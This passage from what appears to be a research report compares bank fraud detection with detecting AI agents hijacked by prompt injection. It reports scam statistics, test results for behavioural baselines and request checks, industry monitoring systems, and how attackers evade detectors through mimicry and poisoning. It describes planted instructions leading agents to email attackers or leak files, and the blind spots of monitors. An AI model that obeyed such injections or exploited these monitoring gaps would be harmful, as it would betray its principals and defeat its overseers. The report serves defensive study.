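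| Period | Authorised scams | Unauthorised fraud | Scams as a share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £421m | £784m | 35% |
| 2024 | £484m | £744m | 39% |
| 2025 | £576m | £703m | 45% |
| First half of 2026 | £316m | £344m | 48% |

The value of fraudulent bank transfers in the European Economic Area rose by 24% to €2.5 billion in 2024, and the EBA and ECB attribute more than half of that to manipulation of the payer. The EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was designed for, but manipulation needs new countermeasures.

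UK Finance divides scams into two groups, and agent hijacks can resemble either. In malicious redirection, the customer means to pay a real recipient, such as a solicitor handling a house purchase, but a criminal supplies different account details. An injected email could give false account details to an agent that pays invoices. In a malicious payee scam, the money goes to the intended recipient, who never provides the promised goods or investment. Planted text on a web page could persuade a shopping agent to choose a dishonest seller.

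A payment history is more useful against redirection, because the new account number differs from the one the solicitor or supplier has used before. Banks can also check whether the recipient's name matches the account. Redirection fell from over half of British scam losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses to malicious payees rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. These trends could have many causes, but they fit the idea that fraud is harder to stop when the payment details match what the customer intended.

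### What banks' models achieve against scams

British banks report how much attempted unauthorised fraud they stop, but UK Finance gives no equivalent figure for authorised scams. These scams are hard to detect partly because they can begin with small payments that don't look unusual. Romance scams involve an average of 9.7 payments, worth about £640 each in 2025. By the time the victim sends a large sum, paying the recipient is already part of the victim's normal behaviour.

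The best available detection figures come from a trial by the operator of Britain's bank payment systems. Visa, which now sells its system, was one of three companies that tested models on past transactions. According to Visa (2024), its model found 54% of the fraudulent payments that had got past the banks' own detectors. The average for the three companies was 40%, with five false alarms for each fraud found.

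That ratio gives a precision of about 17%, which is high for such a rare event. If one payment in 10,000 were a fraud that the banks missed, a model that caught 40% of these frauds at this ratio would flag only 0.02% of legitimate payments. The behavioural detectors of hijacked agents described earlier flagged between 4.5% and 28% of legitimate sessions.

But the trial provides little evidence about individual baselines. Visa's model used data from many banks and scored the recipient as well as the payer, so it could detect an account collecting money from unrelated victims. A company that runs many agents could look for a similar pattern, such as an address that suddenly starts receiving files from dozens of principals, but it would rarely know what other companies' agents had sent there.

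Visa's forecast that its system could prevent up to £330 million of scam losses a year looks too high. That is 54% of scam losses and unauthorised remote banking fraud combined. For scams alone, 54% would be about £250 million, and banks would prevent that much only if they stopped every payment the model flagged.

Banks also rely on people. Some have specialist teams that talk to customers who are about to pay a scammer. Staff call this "breaking the spell". Branch staff can also call the police if they suspect a scam, and UK Finance credits that scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025. A good detector makes those conversations possible, but may not stop the payment by itself.

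### What happened when banks had to pay

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of domestic scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported in June 2026 that no other country required this. In the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, compared with 38% of losses from card fraud.

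The regulator, the PSR (2026), says firms reimbursed 88% of the losses covered by the rule in its first 18 months. The share across all authorised scams was lower, at 65% in the first half of 2026, because the rule excludes international payments and larger businesses, among other things. Firms rejected only 3% of claims on the grounds that the customer had been careless, and the PSR found no sign that customers had become much less cautious.

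The rule gave firms a financial reason to improve their detectors. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the PSR, found that most of the 23 firms it examined had strengthened their monitoring since 2023. (APP stands for "authorised push payment", the industry's name for these transfers.) Some replaced simple limits on payment size with checks based on the type of scam and the customer's risk. After a review led by its chief executive, one firm introduced new machine-learning models, a way to hold risky payments, and closer monitoring of incoming money. Its losses were about half what it had forecast.

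Receiving firms changed too. Before, they seldom paid anything when a criminal used one of their accounts to collect stolen money, so they had less reason to look for such accounts.

Frontier Economics estimates that the value of scams covered by its data fell 21% from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year. The drop was largest at firms that previously had the highest fraud rates. One would expect this if the rule worked, but those firms also had the most room to improve, and there were no unaffected firms for comparison.

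The estimate seems to conflict with the 19% rise in losses that UK Finance reported for 2025, but Frontier Economics counted scams by payment date, whereas UK Finance counts them when a firm closes the claim and includes payments outside the rule. UK Finance (2026) objected that the evaluation, which counted only losses reported within six months, would miss many romance and investment scams, because victims may not recognise them for months or years. The evaluation is therefore good evidence of a fall in scams that victims notice quickly, but the trend in slower ones remains uncertain.

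Some criminals probably moved to international scams, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses from those scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That increase is more than half the estimated domestic saving, though nobody knows how much of the increase the rule caused.

No comparable scheme reimburses victims of agent hijacking, which could affect where companies set their thresholds. In the earlier email example, asking the principal was worthwhile if the probability of a hijack was above 0.1%. Suppose the company running the agent bears the full cost of annoying its customers but only a tenth of the damage from a hijack. Asking is then worthwhile for the company only above 1%. If 0.9% of alarms are real, the company would do better financially to let every flagged email through, even though its customers would be worse off.

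### Comparing actions that have little in common

A bank can describe most payments with the same few fields, such as the amount, recipient, time and channel. An agent might send an email, edit a spreadsheet and run a command within a minute, and each action takes different arguments. Even two emails to the same person can have different consequences depending on the attachment.

A detector that tracks more features has more chances to catch a hijack, but it is also more likely to see something new in legitimate work. Suppose it tracks 20 independent features, and each has a 1% chance of taking a new value in any legitimate action. The chance that at least one is new is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, so a detector that raised an alarm for any new value would flag nearly one legitimate action in five. Combining the features into a single score helps, but the developer still has to decide how much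 each kind of novelty should count.

A bank can also set its threshold by the amount of the payment, but files have no comparable measure of what is at stake. A short text file might hold a shopping list or the password to a company's servers, so the detector has to check the file's contents as well as whether the access fits the principal's habits.

### Hijacks that nobody reports

Scams provide fewer labelled examples of fraud than the disputed charges that card issuers learn from. One claims company's data suggest that victims of investment scams take 18 months on average to report them, and only half of the scam victims in a survey cited by Frontier Economics had sought reimbursement.

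Hijacks could be even harder to notice than card fraud. If an agent copies a file to an attacker, the principal still has the original and receives no bill. The agent's final reply may not mention the copying either, and attacks in the Gray Swan competition usually had to avoid any such mention. A developer can build a baseline of normal behaviour without labelled hijacks, but needs them to measure how many hijacks the baseline misses.

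Missing labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the detector catches 60 of 100 hijacks. If principals notice only eight of the other 40, the developer knows about 68 hijacks and calculates a detection rate of 88%, when the true rate is 60%. The 32 unnoticed hijacks also remain in the traces as examples of normal behaviour.

Developers can partly make up for this by planting harmless test instructions in the material their own agents read. The tests produce reliable labels, but only for attacks they have thought of.

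### Losses that cannot be reversed

Card fraud is unusually easy to put right. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, and the card issuer can often reclaim a disputed payment from the shop. The issuer can therefore let some doubtful purchases through and correct its mistakes later.

Bank transfers are harder to reverse than card payments. Under the British reimbursement rule, sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims. Most victims got their money back because the firms compensated them. Stolen money can still be replaced, though, and the £85,000 reimbursement cap covers more than 99% of eligible claims in full.

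A principal can restore a file that a hijacked agent deletes, but can't recall a client list that it leaks. The leak may also harm the clients, who never agreed to use the agent. To prevent a leak, a detector has to catch it before it happens, or the software has to delay the action long enough for a check. Banks accept the same trade-off when they hold risky payments, because the holds also delay honest customers.

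### When the agent changes and the principal does not

A cardholder's habits usually change because of something in their life, such as a new job or a holiday, but an agent's behaviour can change overnight because its developer has replaced the underlying model. The old model might have emailed each member of a team separately, while the new one sends a single email to all of them. The new model might also start searching old messages before it writes a reply. The principal's wishes are the same, but the baseline still describes the old model's behaviour.

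Comparing agents with each other helps a detector recognise harmless updates, such as a new tool that they all gain at once. But an attacker who sends the same injection to a thousand inboxes can also change many agents' behaviour on the same day. A detector that dismissed every widespread change as an update would miss the attack. It should at least check whether the change began with the update's release and whether it appears in agents that haven't read a suspicious email.

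A better design would use separate baselines for the principal's choices and the agent's working methods. The baseline for whom the principal pays, which files they share and how much they spend should remain valid after a model update. The order, number and timing of tool calls depend mainly on the model, and the developer can relearn them for each version. The split isn't perfect, since a new model may also choose different suppliers when the principal leaves the choice open.

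Before releasing a model, developers can run it on recorded tasks in a test environment and measure how its behaviour differs from the old model's. Card issuers can't test in advance how their customers' spending will change. The tests would give the new baseline a reasonable starting point, provided the recorded tasks resembled the principal's real work.

### Evidence that agents add

The clearest advantage over card fraud detection is having a record of what the principal asked for. A bank that sees a transfer to a new account has to guess its purpose or ask the customer, whom a scammer may have coached to lie. An agent's software already has the principal's request, recorded before the agent opened the attacker's email. A vague request such as "deal with my email" is less useful, because it could justify almost anything.

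The trace also shows what came before the action. A card issuer seldom knows what a customer was reading before a purchase, but a detector can register that an agent opened a stranger's email and then, for the first time, contacted an address in it. In principle, the detector could rerun the task without that email and check whether the agent still takes the action. If it doesn't, the email probably caused the action. That would be strong evidence of a hijack if the principal hadn't asked the agent to follow instructions in the email, though ordinary emails also influence what an agent legitimately does.

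Some agents are much more regular than people. An agent that matches invoices to orders and pays 40 approved suppliers has no holidays or new hobbies to change its spending, so a payment to a 41st supplier would stand out and false alarms would be few. A fixed list of approved suppliers would catch the same payment without any statistics, so for very narrow agents a baseline is most useful for what the list can't cover, such as an unusually large invoice from an approved supplier. General assistants need a baseline more, because nobody can write a complete list for them, but their habits are less regular and therefore harder to learn.

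### How payment networks are replacing lost signals

Card networks have had to deal with these problems directly, because agents now shop on their customers' behalf. Their new schemes add evidence about which agent is paying and what its principal allowed.

Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that a customer can authorise a particular agent to use. A stolen token is therefore less useful than a stolen card number. Visa's design also lets customers set spending limits and conditions. In October 2025, Visa added the Trusted Agent Protocol, under which an approved agent cryptographically signs its requests. A shop can check the signature to distinguish the agent from an unknown bot, which restores some of the information the customer's device used to provide.

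These measures verify the agent's identity, which hijacking does not change, so a hijacked agent's signature is still valid. Spending limits restrict the damage but do not reveal the hijack.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies, also records the customer's intention. It does this with "mandates", digitally signed statements of what the customer has authorised. If the customer is present, they approve the exact basket and price, and a hijacked agent can't change either without invalidating the approval. If the customer is away, they sign the conditions in advance, for example that the agent may buy a pair of running shoes for up to £100. A separate mandate can show the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present, so the issuer can judge agents' purchases and the customer's own by different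 standards.

A mandate is a request check that a shop or bank can verify without any record of the customer's habits. It would stop a hijacked agent from spending the shoe money on gift cards. But planted text could still steer the agent to a dishonest shop that charges £95 for shoes it never sends, because that purchase meets all the mandate's conditions. This is the agent's version of a purchase scam, the type that made up 71% of British authorised scam cases in 2025. The customer's history might show that the shop is new to them, but so are many honest shops. The shop's record with other customers would probably be more informative.

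The protocols also depend on a payment network between the agent and the recipient. The network can refuse a payment that lacks a valid mandate, and its rules can determine who pays when something goes wrong. When an agent emails a file, the mail system delivers it without proof that the principal approved. A company could require such proof before its own agents send sensitive files, but it would have to build the check itself and decide which files need it.

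## Tests and deployments of baselines on agents

Card issuers have used individual baselines for decades, but hardly anyone has tested one on AI agents. In the most direct test, Shavit ran a baseline and a request check against the same attacks in November 2026. The request check caught 76% of the hijacked tool calls, and the baseline caught 7%. When a stranger took over the agent instead, the baseline did better and the request check did no better than chance.

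### Twelve invented principals

Public benchmarks consist of separate tasks, so they contain no principals with a history. Shavit invented twelve principals, giving each a pace of work and a mix of email, calendar, file and other tasks from a set of 40 office tasks in AgentDojo. Each session was a sequence of 20 to 30 tasks, or about 51 tool calls, and Shavit trained each principal's baseline on 24 earlier sessions.

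Shavit then simulated three attacks. In a takeover, the session switched partway through to the tasks of another principal, the one whose usual mix of tasks differed most from the original principal's. In gradual drift, the other principal's tasks became steadily more common. In a hijack, one or two of the original principal's own tasks contained a successful injection, and only the calls made for the attacker counted as attacks.

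The table shows the share of attack calls that each detector caught when set to flag 5% of legitimate calls.

| Detector | Takeover | Gradual drift | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the principal's earlier sessions | 24% | 13% | 7% |
| Baseline from the current session only | 12% | 15% | 11% |
| Request check | 5% | 5% | 76% |
| Flagging calls at random | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The baseline's 7% for hijacks may be no better than chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 11%. Its 24% for takeovers is clearly above chance. A takeover session contained about 25 calls made for the stranger. At these rates, the baseline would flag about seven calls in such a session, compared with two or three in a legitimate one, so a security team could look for sessions with many alarms. A hijacked session contained only about two calls made for the attacker, so its total number of alarms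 would look normal.

Comparing the two baselines comes closest to testing whether a principal's history helps. Using the history doubled the detection of takeovers. For drift and hijacks, the baseline that used only the current session did at least as well, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### How the request check works

Before the agent reads any outside material, Shavit's software gives a language model the principal's request and a list of all the agent's tools. The model writes a plan that can restrict the agent to the tools the task needs, fix arguments that the request specifies (such as a named recipient), and require certain steps to happen in order. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the plan. Writing the plan takes about 3.6 seconds per task, and each check takes about six microseconds.

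In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is invited to a networking event and what their email addresses are. The plan contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an attacker, which the agent follows. Sending email isn't in the plan, so the check blocks the call. The attacker can't add it, because the model wrote the plan before the agent opened the event.

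The same design prevents the check from detecting a takeover. The check writes a new plan for each task, and after a takeover the stranger sets the tasks. If the stranger asks the agent to send out a customer list, the plan allows it. The baseline might detect the takeover because it compares the stranger's activity with what the principal usually does.

Other request checks work without a written plan. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes one called MELON, which compares the agent's next action with what it would do without the user's task. If the action stays the same, the outside material probably caused it. Another, AttriGuard, reruns the agent with outside material's influence weakened and looks for actions that disappear. Both methods require control of the running agent, whereas a baseline can work from logs alone.

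### Why the baseline missed the hijacks

Shavit's baseline summarises which tools the agent used in its last 20 calls and how quickly it made them, but not who received a message, so one email to an attacker barely changes it. The invented principals also made detection harder, because all twelve drew on the same 40 tasks and differed only in their mix and pace, whereas real people also have their own correspondents, suppliers and files. Shavit acknowledges that richer behavioural data might work better.

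The experiment is therefore good evidence that a record of which tools an agent uses, and how quickly, won't catch a hijack of one or two tool calls. It is much weaker evidence about a baseline that records recipients and attachments, which nobody has yet tested against hijacks in the same way.

A weak baseline also limits how a developer can combine the two methods. An earlier example ran the request check only after a baseline alarm, so as to ask the principal fewer questions. With Shavit's baseline, 93% of hijacked calls would never reach the check, so that arrangement would be nearly useless. Because each comparison is so fast, running the check on every call makes more sense.

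Shavit also tried merging the two by giving the baseline a summary of the check's recent verdicts. This reduced its detection of takeovers from 24% to 20% and of drift from 13% to 9%, because the verdicts contained no information about who was asking. Detection of hijacks rose from 7% to 12%, but the check alone detected far more. It would be more useful to know whether a baseline can catch the hijacks that the check allows, but the benchmark included only 59 such calls, too few for a clear answer.

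### The cost in legitimate work

The comparison partly obscures the false positives that came with the request check's 76% detection rate. The check can give only a few different verdicts, so Shavit broke ties at random to reach a false-positive rate of exactly 5%. In a wider test on all four of AgentDojo's task suites, the same version of the check flagged 17% of legitimate calls.

That wider test replayed recorded runs of 76 tasks, with and without attacks. The table counts an attack as successful if the agent reached the harmful step and the check did not flag it. The third column includes both flags that block a call and flags that send it for review.

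| Limits in the plan | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks flagged | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16% | 16% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 33% | 16% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40% | 31% |
| Tools and arguments, with private lookups exempt | 4.3% | 25% | 9% |

The list of tools provides most of the protection. Requiring a fixed order of steps stops few further attacks and nearly doubles the share of legitimate tasks that the check blocks, because agents often do the same job in a different order. Some false alarms are unavoidable with this method because at least 15% of the legitimate tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out.

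The last row shows a simple improvement. Shavit exempted calls that only look something up in the principal's own mail, calendar or files, reasoning that an attacker gains nothing until the agent writes or sends something. The exemption didn't increase successful attacks. Web page fetches still needed checking, because an agent can leak data by putting it in the address it requests. When Shavit exempted them too, successful attacks against the strictest version rose from 2.0% to 5.8%.

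A second language model can remove some of the remaining false alarms. It receives the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but none of the outside material, so an injection in an email can't reach it directly. On one of the three sets of plans that Shavit generated, it reduced the share of legitimate tasks flagged from 28% to 21% and didn't release any of the 226 harmful calls it reviewed. Each review took about 3.6 seconds.

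Even if 21% of tasks are flagged, a principal who gives an agent 20 tasks a day would see about four flags, enough to encourage the approval fatigue described earlier. The check can also miss attacks when a request is vague. About 61% of the steps in the plans placed no limits on a tool's arguments, so if the principal asks the agent to send an email without naming the recipient, the plan would allow an email to an attacker as well as to a colleague.

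A simpler defence in AgentDojo, a filter that asks a language model which tools a task needs and hides the rest from the agent, did nearly as well. It reduced successful attacks to 6.5%, and the agent completed 70% of legitimate tasks, compared with 67% without the filter. Hiding a tool may be less disruptive than blocking a call because the agent can plan with the tools it has. Shavit's replays couldn't measure how an agent would adapt and counted every blocked task as a failure, so they probably overstate how many legitimate tasks the check would stop. They may also overstate its protection, because a hijacked agent might respond to a block by trying another way to carry out the attack.

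### A standing role for each principal

Shavit suggested basing the plan on each principal's standing role instead of the current request, but did not test the idea. A takeover would then stand out as a departure from what that principal normally sets out to do.

For example, an engineer's role might include editing code, reading bug reports and writing to the project team. If a stranger takes over the engineer's agent and asks for salary files, the request check allows the action because the stranger asked for it, but the action falls outside the engineer's role. A role could also be used from the principal's first day, whereas a statistical baseline needs a history.

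The idea seems more promising for takeovers than for hijacks. A role has to cover everything the principal might reasonably do, which makes it broader than any single request. Many hijacks would therefore fit within it. If the engineer often emails design documents to outside contractors, an injected instruction to email one to a fake contractor would match the role. Somebody would also have to update the role when the engineer changed jobs, or it would produce the same false alarms as an outdated baseline.

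### An older agent

The recorded runs came from the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which followed nearly half of the injections. Shavit tried the same attack in 20 live runs of a newer model, GPT-5.2. The model read the injected text in every run but never followed it, so there were no hijackings for a defence to prevent.

Zero successes in 20 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 14%. But the result means that the figures measure how well each method detects one style of attack on an older agent that is easier to hijack. Injections that work on newer models may lead to actions that look more like part of the task. Shavit also did not test attackers who adapt to the detector.

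The relative results for takeovers and hijacks are more likely to hold than the exact percentages, because they follow from what each method compares. Whichever model is used, a request check doesn't include information about who is asking, and a summary of 20 calls always dilutes the effect of any single call.

### Which addresses count as familiar

The obvious way to improve Shavit's baseline is to add recipients. Yu and Guo's fraud-inspired detector flags new recipients and new file paths, but both flags rely on the shared reference set described earlier, not on one principal's history.

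Yu and Guo measured how much each group of features mattered. The detector stopped 94% of the simulated attacks in this experiment when it used all its features. It stopped 76% without the eleven features that track behaviour across turns, which include the two novelty flags, and 87% with only those eleven.

These results don't show how much the novelty flags contributed, because their group also contains features that closely match the attacks Yu and Guo generated. In one type of attack, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails someone outside, and one feature counts the turns between those two steps. A simple keyword filter stopped 68% of the attacks without any behavioural features. Yu and Guo did not test the value of personal history, which would require replacing the shared reference set with one for each principal and keeping everything else the same.

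DriftNet, Pinjari and Saint-Germain's detector, comes closer to using a personal record. It receives the user's contact list and checks whether each action involves an email or web address outside the user's known contacts and organisation. A small neural network uses these checks and the text of every step to predict whether the session was hijacked and which steps the attacker caused.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained DriftNet on some tasks from their own AgentDrift benchmark and tested it on others. It caught 98.5% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flagged 1.5% of those that weren't hijacked. DriftNet caught 99% of the sessions in which the agent obeyed the attacker for only one or two steps and then went back to work. A simple detector that counted features such as outside recipients and suspicious words caught 11% of them.

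DriftNet flagged 0.5% of the email and banking sessions that contained no hijack, but 3.9% of such web sessions, a figure based on only six false alarms. Pinjari and Saint-Germain link the web errors to legitimate visits to sites outside the user's known addresses. People often send an agent to the web to find something new, so an unfamiliar site is weak evidence of a hijack. An unfamiliar email recipient is probably stronger evidence, because most people write to new addresses less often than they visit new sites.

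A higher threshold wouldn't help much. DriftNet gave 12 of its 14 false alarms a probability of hijacking above 99%, and gave 11 of the 12 hijacks it missed a probability below 12%. In 11 of those missed sessions, the hijacked actions stayed inside the user's own systems. The agent froze a bank card, for instance, or moved an email to another folder. A record of familiar addresses can't detect harm that involves no address. (Some of these misses may be errors in the benchmark, since nine of the twelve sessions contained no readable instruction at the point where the attack supposedly entered.)

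The headline figures also probably overstate how well DriftNet works. DriftNet reads the text of the sessions, and the October study described earlier found that AgentDrift's text reveals which sessions are attacks. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found a similar shortcut. Each session is set in an invented world of people and companies, and they could classify 87% of the test sessions correctly just by looking up which world each belonged to, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer. They did not measure how well DriftNet works without the contact list, so the list's contribution is uncertain.

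If the error rates held in ordinary use and one session in 1,000 contained a hijack, about 6% of DriftNet's alarms would be for actual hijacks. For web sessions alone, the share would be about 2.5%.

### A baseline for a fixed workflow

Baselines seem to work better when an agent does one job in much the same way each time. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that builds a baseline for each agent, rather than each principal, by learning the agent's normal workflow from its past tool calls.

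TraceAegis first works out which tools normally follow which others. For example, a clinic's agent always extracts a patient's symptoms before recommending a department, but may consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. The system treats those two departments as interchangeable and splits each past session into short sequences, such as symptoms followed by orthopaedics.

A language model then summarises the conditions under which each sequence occurs. For example, if past patients with knee pain and others with arm pain went to orthopaedics, the rule for that department includes both symptoms. TraceAegis flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

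Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each agent had 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. The table compares the language model DeepSeek-V3 with and without TraceAegis. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and accuracy, which imply about 300 normal sessions in each test.

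| Agent and detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic, language model alone | 78% | 5% |
| Clinic, with TraceAegis | 96% | 3% |
| Purchasing, language model alone | 76% | 4% |
| Purchasing, with TraceAegis | 93% | 7% |

The workflow baseline caught many anomalies that the model alone missed, but it also caused more false alarms for the purchasing agent. Not all the anomalies resembled hijacks. Some came from small changes to a normal request or a tool's response, and a clinic agent that chooses the wrong department may simply have made a mistake.

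Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find software vulnerabilities. In one attack, the company's own testers hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. The agent then wrote its report before checking its findings, reversing its normal order. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such disruptions, or 94%.

This is the most realistic of the detection tests, but Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate for the company's normal traffic. The agent also followed the same five stages every time, so any change in order stood out. A general assistant might summarise mail in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon, and many of its legitimate sessions would contain a new sequence of steps. Shavit's results support this: requiring a fixed order of steps was the most burdensome part of the request check, even when the plan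 was written for that particular task.

TraceAegis's baseline can also only become more permissive, because new sessions can add relationships between tools but can't remove old ones. If a hijacked session gets into the training logs, the system will continue to accept the behaviour it learned from that session.

### Salesforce's three baselines

Some companies already monitor large numbers of agents in this way. Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform on which businesses build agents to work with their customer records. Two data scientists on its security staff, Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang, described their monitoring system at the [un]prompted conference in March 2026 (Handelman, 2026, *[un]prompted 2026*).

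A written summary of the talk, *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026), describes a system that combines baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation. The platform handles about 1.8 million prompts a day from 55,000 organisations, which run more than 12,000 active agents. The system updates its baselines daily and measures how many standard deviations each session lies from normal.

The most useful features were simple ones, such as how often an agent queries the database in a session, what share of the available data it reads, and whether it opens fields it has rarely or never used, especially fields containing personal information. The team also tried scoring each query's complexity, expecting attackers to write complicated ones. That failed because the agent writes the queries, so their complexity mostly reflected the agent's design.

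Using three baselines helps filter out harmless changes. If a salesperson starts working on a new region, their activity may depart sharply from their own baseline but stay within the agent's and the organisation's. The team found that baselines for each agent within its organisation produced far fewer false alarms than baselines for users alone, because an agent built for one purpose is more predictable than a person. Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis* notes more generally that this kind of detection works best when behaviour is consistent.

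Salesforce also had a practical reason to rely on behaviour. The prompts belong to its customers and its security team can't read them, so the team couldn't use a check that needs the request. It can still see which records an agent opened and how many.

Even those records were incomplete at first, because the engineering logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it. The team needed the logs redesigned before it could build separate baselines. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) also lists missing data among the main difficulties of a related trial, which grouped agents by more than 30 behavioural features and looked for outliers.

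### Thirty alerts a day

The Salesforce system processes 1.8 million prompts a day and produces fewer than 30 alerts that need investigation, about one for every 60,000 prompts. If an average session had ten prompts, there would be 180,000 sessions a day, and a detector with DriftNet's false-positive rate of 1.5% would raise about 2,700 false alarms.

But the summary gives no detection rate, and one can't be worked out from the number of alerts. Any detector can produce 30 alerts a day if its threshold is high enough, and the speakers recommended adjusting the system to produce a manageable number. If one prompt in 100,000 led to abuse, there would be 18 such prompts a day, and the 30 alerts could include all of them or none. The summary also gives no precision figure, and the team was still working out how to record which alerts had been correct.

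The system also targets a wider problem than hijacking, so a user who misuses an agent, or an agent with excessive permissions, could trigger the same alert as an injection. Its features are suited to detecting the theft of large amounts of data, since an agent that suddenly reads an entire customer table will differ from its past behaviour in several ways. A hijack that sends one familiar record to a new address might not change any of the features described in the talk.

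Slow detection is a more basic limitation. At the time of the talk, the system was a pilot that analysed sessions in batches and took 12 to 24 hours to detect a problem. That was too late to prevent a file from leaking, although the team could still stop an attack that continued for several days. Salesforce planned to score sessions as they ran and shut down extreme cases automatically, but only after its own staff had tested the system by attacking it.

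The team also expects many false alarms during a new agent's first 14 days, and advises warning analysts about them so that the analysts don't lose trust in the system. A real hijack during that period would be easy to overlook among the false alarms.

A language model writes analysts a plain explanation of what was unusual in each alert. The team chose a simple distance calculation over a more complex and possibly more accurate model because the language model could explain it reliably.

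### A statistical filter before a language model

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection uses a language model in the detection itself. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google made it available in September to selected customers of its business platform for agents. A lightweight statistical check scans every session for unusual activity, and a language model then examines the flagged sessions. Each finding includes a severity level, an explanation and recommended actions.

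In one example, an agent can list a company's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No single call breaks a rule, but the pattern is unusual enough for the language model to examine. The user might be copying the catalogue for a competitor or doing an annual stock check.

This arrangement addresses one weakness of baselines, which is that most unusual activity is harmless. The language model can assess why the agent acted as it did, but only if it has access to the conversation. Google therefore requires customers to record the agent's inputs and outputs in full, the opposite of Salesforce's approach. However, a hijack that looks statistically normal never reaches the language model, as in the arrangement that would have failed with Shavit's baseline.

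Google's system mostly covers risks from the agent's own conduct, such as misusing tools, repeating an action endlessly or abandoning its assigned role. Indirect prompt injection comes under tool misuse. The system is closer to a baseline per agent than to a record of each principal's habits. Google is also developing a way for customers to describe anomalies in their own words and test those descriptions on past traffic, which would let them measure false alarms before turning a rule on.

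### How many organisations have baselines for agents

Security teams are much more interested in such systems than confident in them. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey of security professionals by Abnormal AI, a company that sells behavioural security software. In the survey, 43% named AI agents as the area of behavioural monitoring in which their organisation would invest most over the next two years. About half said their organisation already kept baselines for agents, compared with 76% for users' logins.

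Nearly half of the respondents rated their organisation as not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five rated it very or extremely effective. These ratings are opinions, and few organisations have a reliable count of the hijacks they missed. The split may also reflect different kinds of agent, since a baseline is much easier to learn for an agent that runs the same report every night than for a general assistant.

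Some agents don't run long enough to establish a behavioural baseline. One security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, where a team might see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it. Such an agent can't complete a two-week warm-up, so any useful history would have to belong to the principal or the organisation, and the logs would have to record whom the agent was acting for.

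## How attackers adapt to baselines

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that were designed without considering the detector. An attacker who expects a baseline can mimic the victim's normal behaviour, poison the baseline by gradually introducing bad behaviour, pick victims whose habits are varied enough to hide fraud, or switch to a kind of action that the baseline doesn't cover.

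Researchers have tested mimicry, poisoning and victim selection by adding invented frauds to records of real customers' payments. The evidence on switching comes mainly from national fraud statistics.

### Mimicry against BankSealer

BankSealer placed between 45% and 98% of large, undisguised frauds in the top 1% of its ranking. Carminati and colleagues then tested it against an attacker who had malware on the victim's computer, a copy of the victim's payment history, knowledge of how BankSealer calculates its scores, and a good estimate of its settings. Even this attacker controlled only the amount and timing of each payment, and the money still had to go to the attacker's own account, which the victim had never paid.

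The attacker aimed for scores in the lower half of the ranking or, in a milder version, the lower three-quarters. The table shows how many of roughly 100 such frauds the bank would find, depending on how many transfers its analysts reviewed.

| Transfers reviewed | Customers with enough history | Including customers with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 19–20% | 5–8% |
| Top 5% | 100% | 30–43% |
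| Top 11% | 100% | 100% |

A bank that could review only 1% of transfers would miss at least four-fifths of the frauds. With five times the staff, it would find them all, at least for customers with enough history, but analysts would have to read about 3,000 transfers. The attacker's copy of the scores was evidently inaccurate, because frauds meant to rank in the lower half ended up in the top 5%.

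BankSealer's check on running totals had helped find small daily frauds, but it was almost useless here because the attacker kept each victim's totals below the check's limits.

The 100 frauds were only 1% of those the attacker had prepared, so staying inconspicuous meant giving up about 99% of the possible takings. Individual profiles also add to the attacker's work, because the attacker has to study each victim separately instead of working out the limits of a single bank-wide profile once and reusing them on every customer.

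### How much it helps to know the detector

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested six fraud detectors against attackers with different levels of knowledge. It used two datasets from one banking group, each covering more than 50,000 customers. Every attacker could see at least a month of the victim's payments and tested planned frauds on a substitute detector. The least informed attacker built the substitute from old data. Others had the bank's current data or knew which features its detector used, and the best informed had an exact copy of the detector.

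The table shows the share of frauds that went undetected when the bank reviewed the top 1% of transfers. The ranges cover three plans, from 20 payments of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000. The second column gives the share of ordinary frauds that each detector missed in an earlier check.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds | Old data | Current data | Features known | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
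| Random forest (many decision trees) | 4% | 60–63% | 57–59% | 52–65% | 100% |
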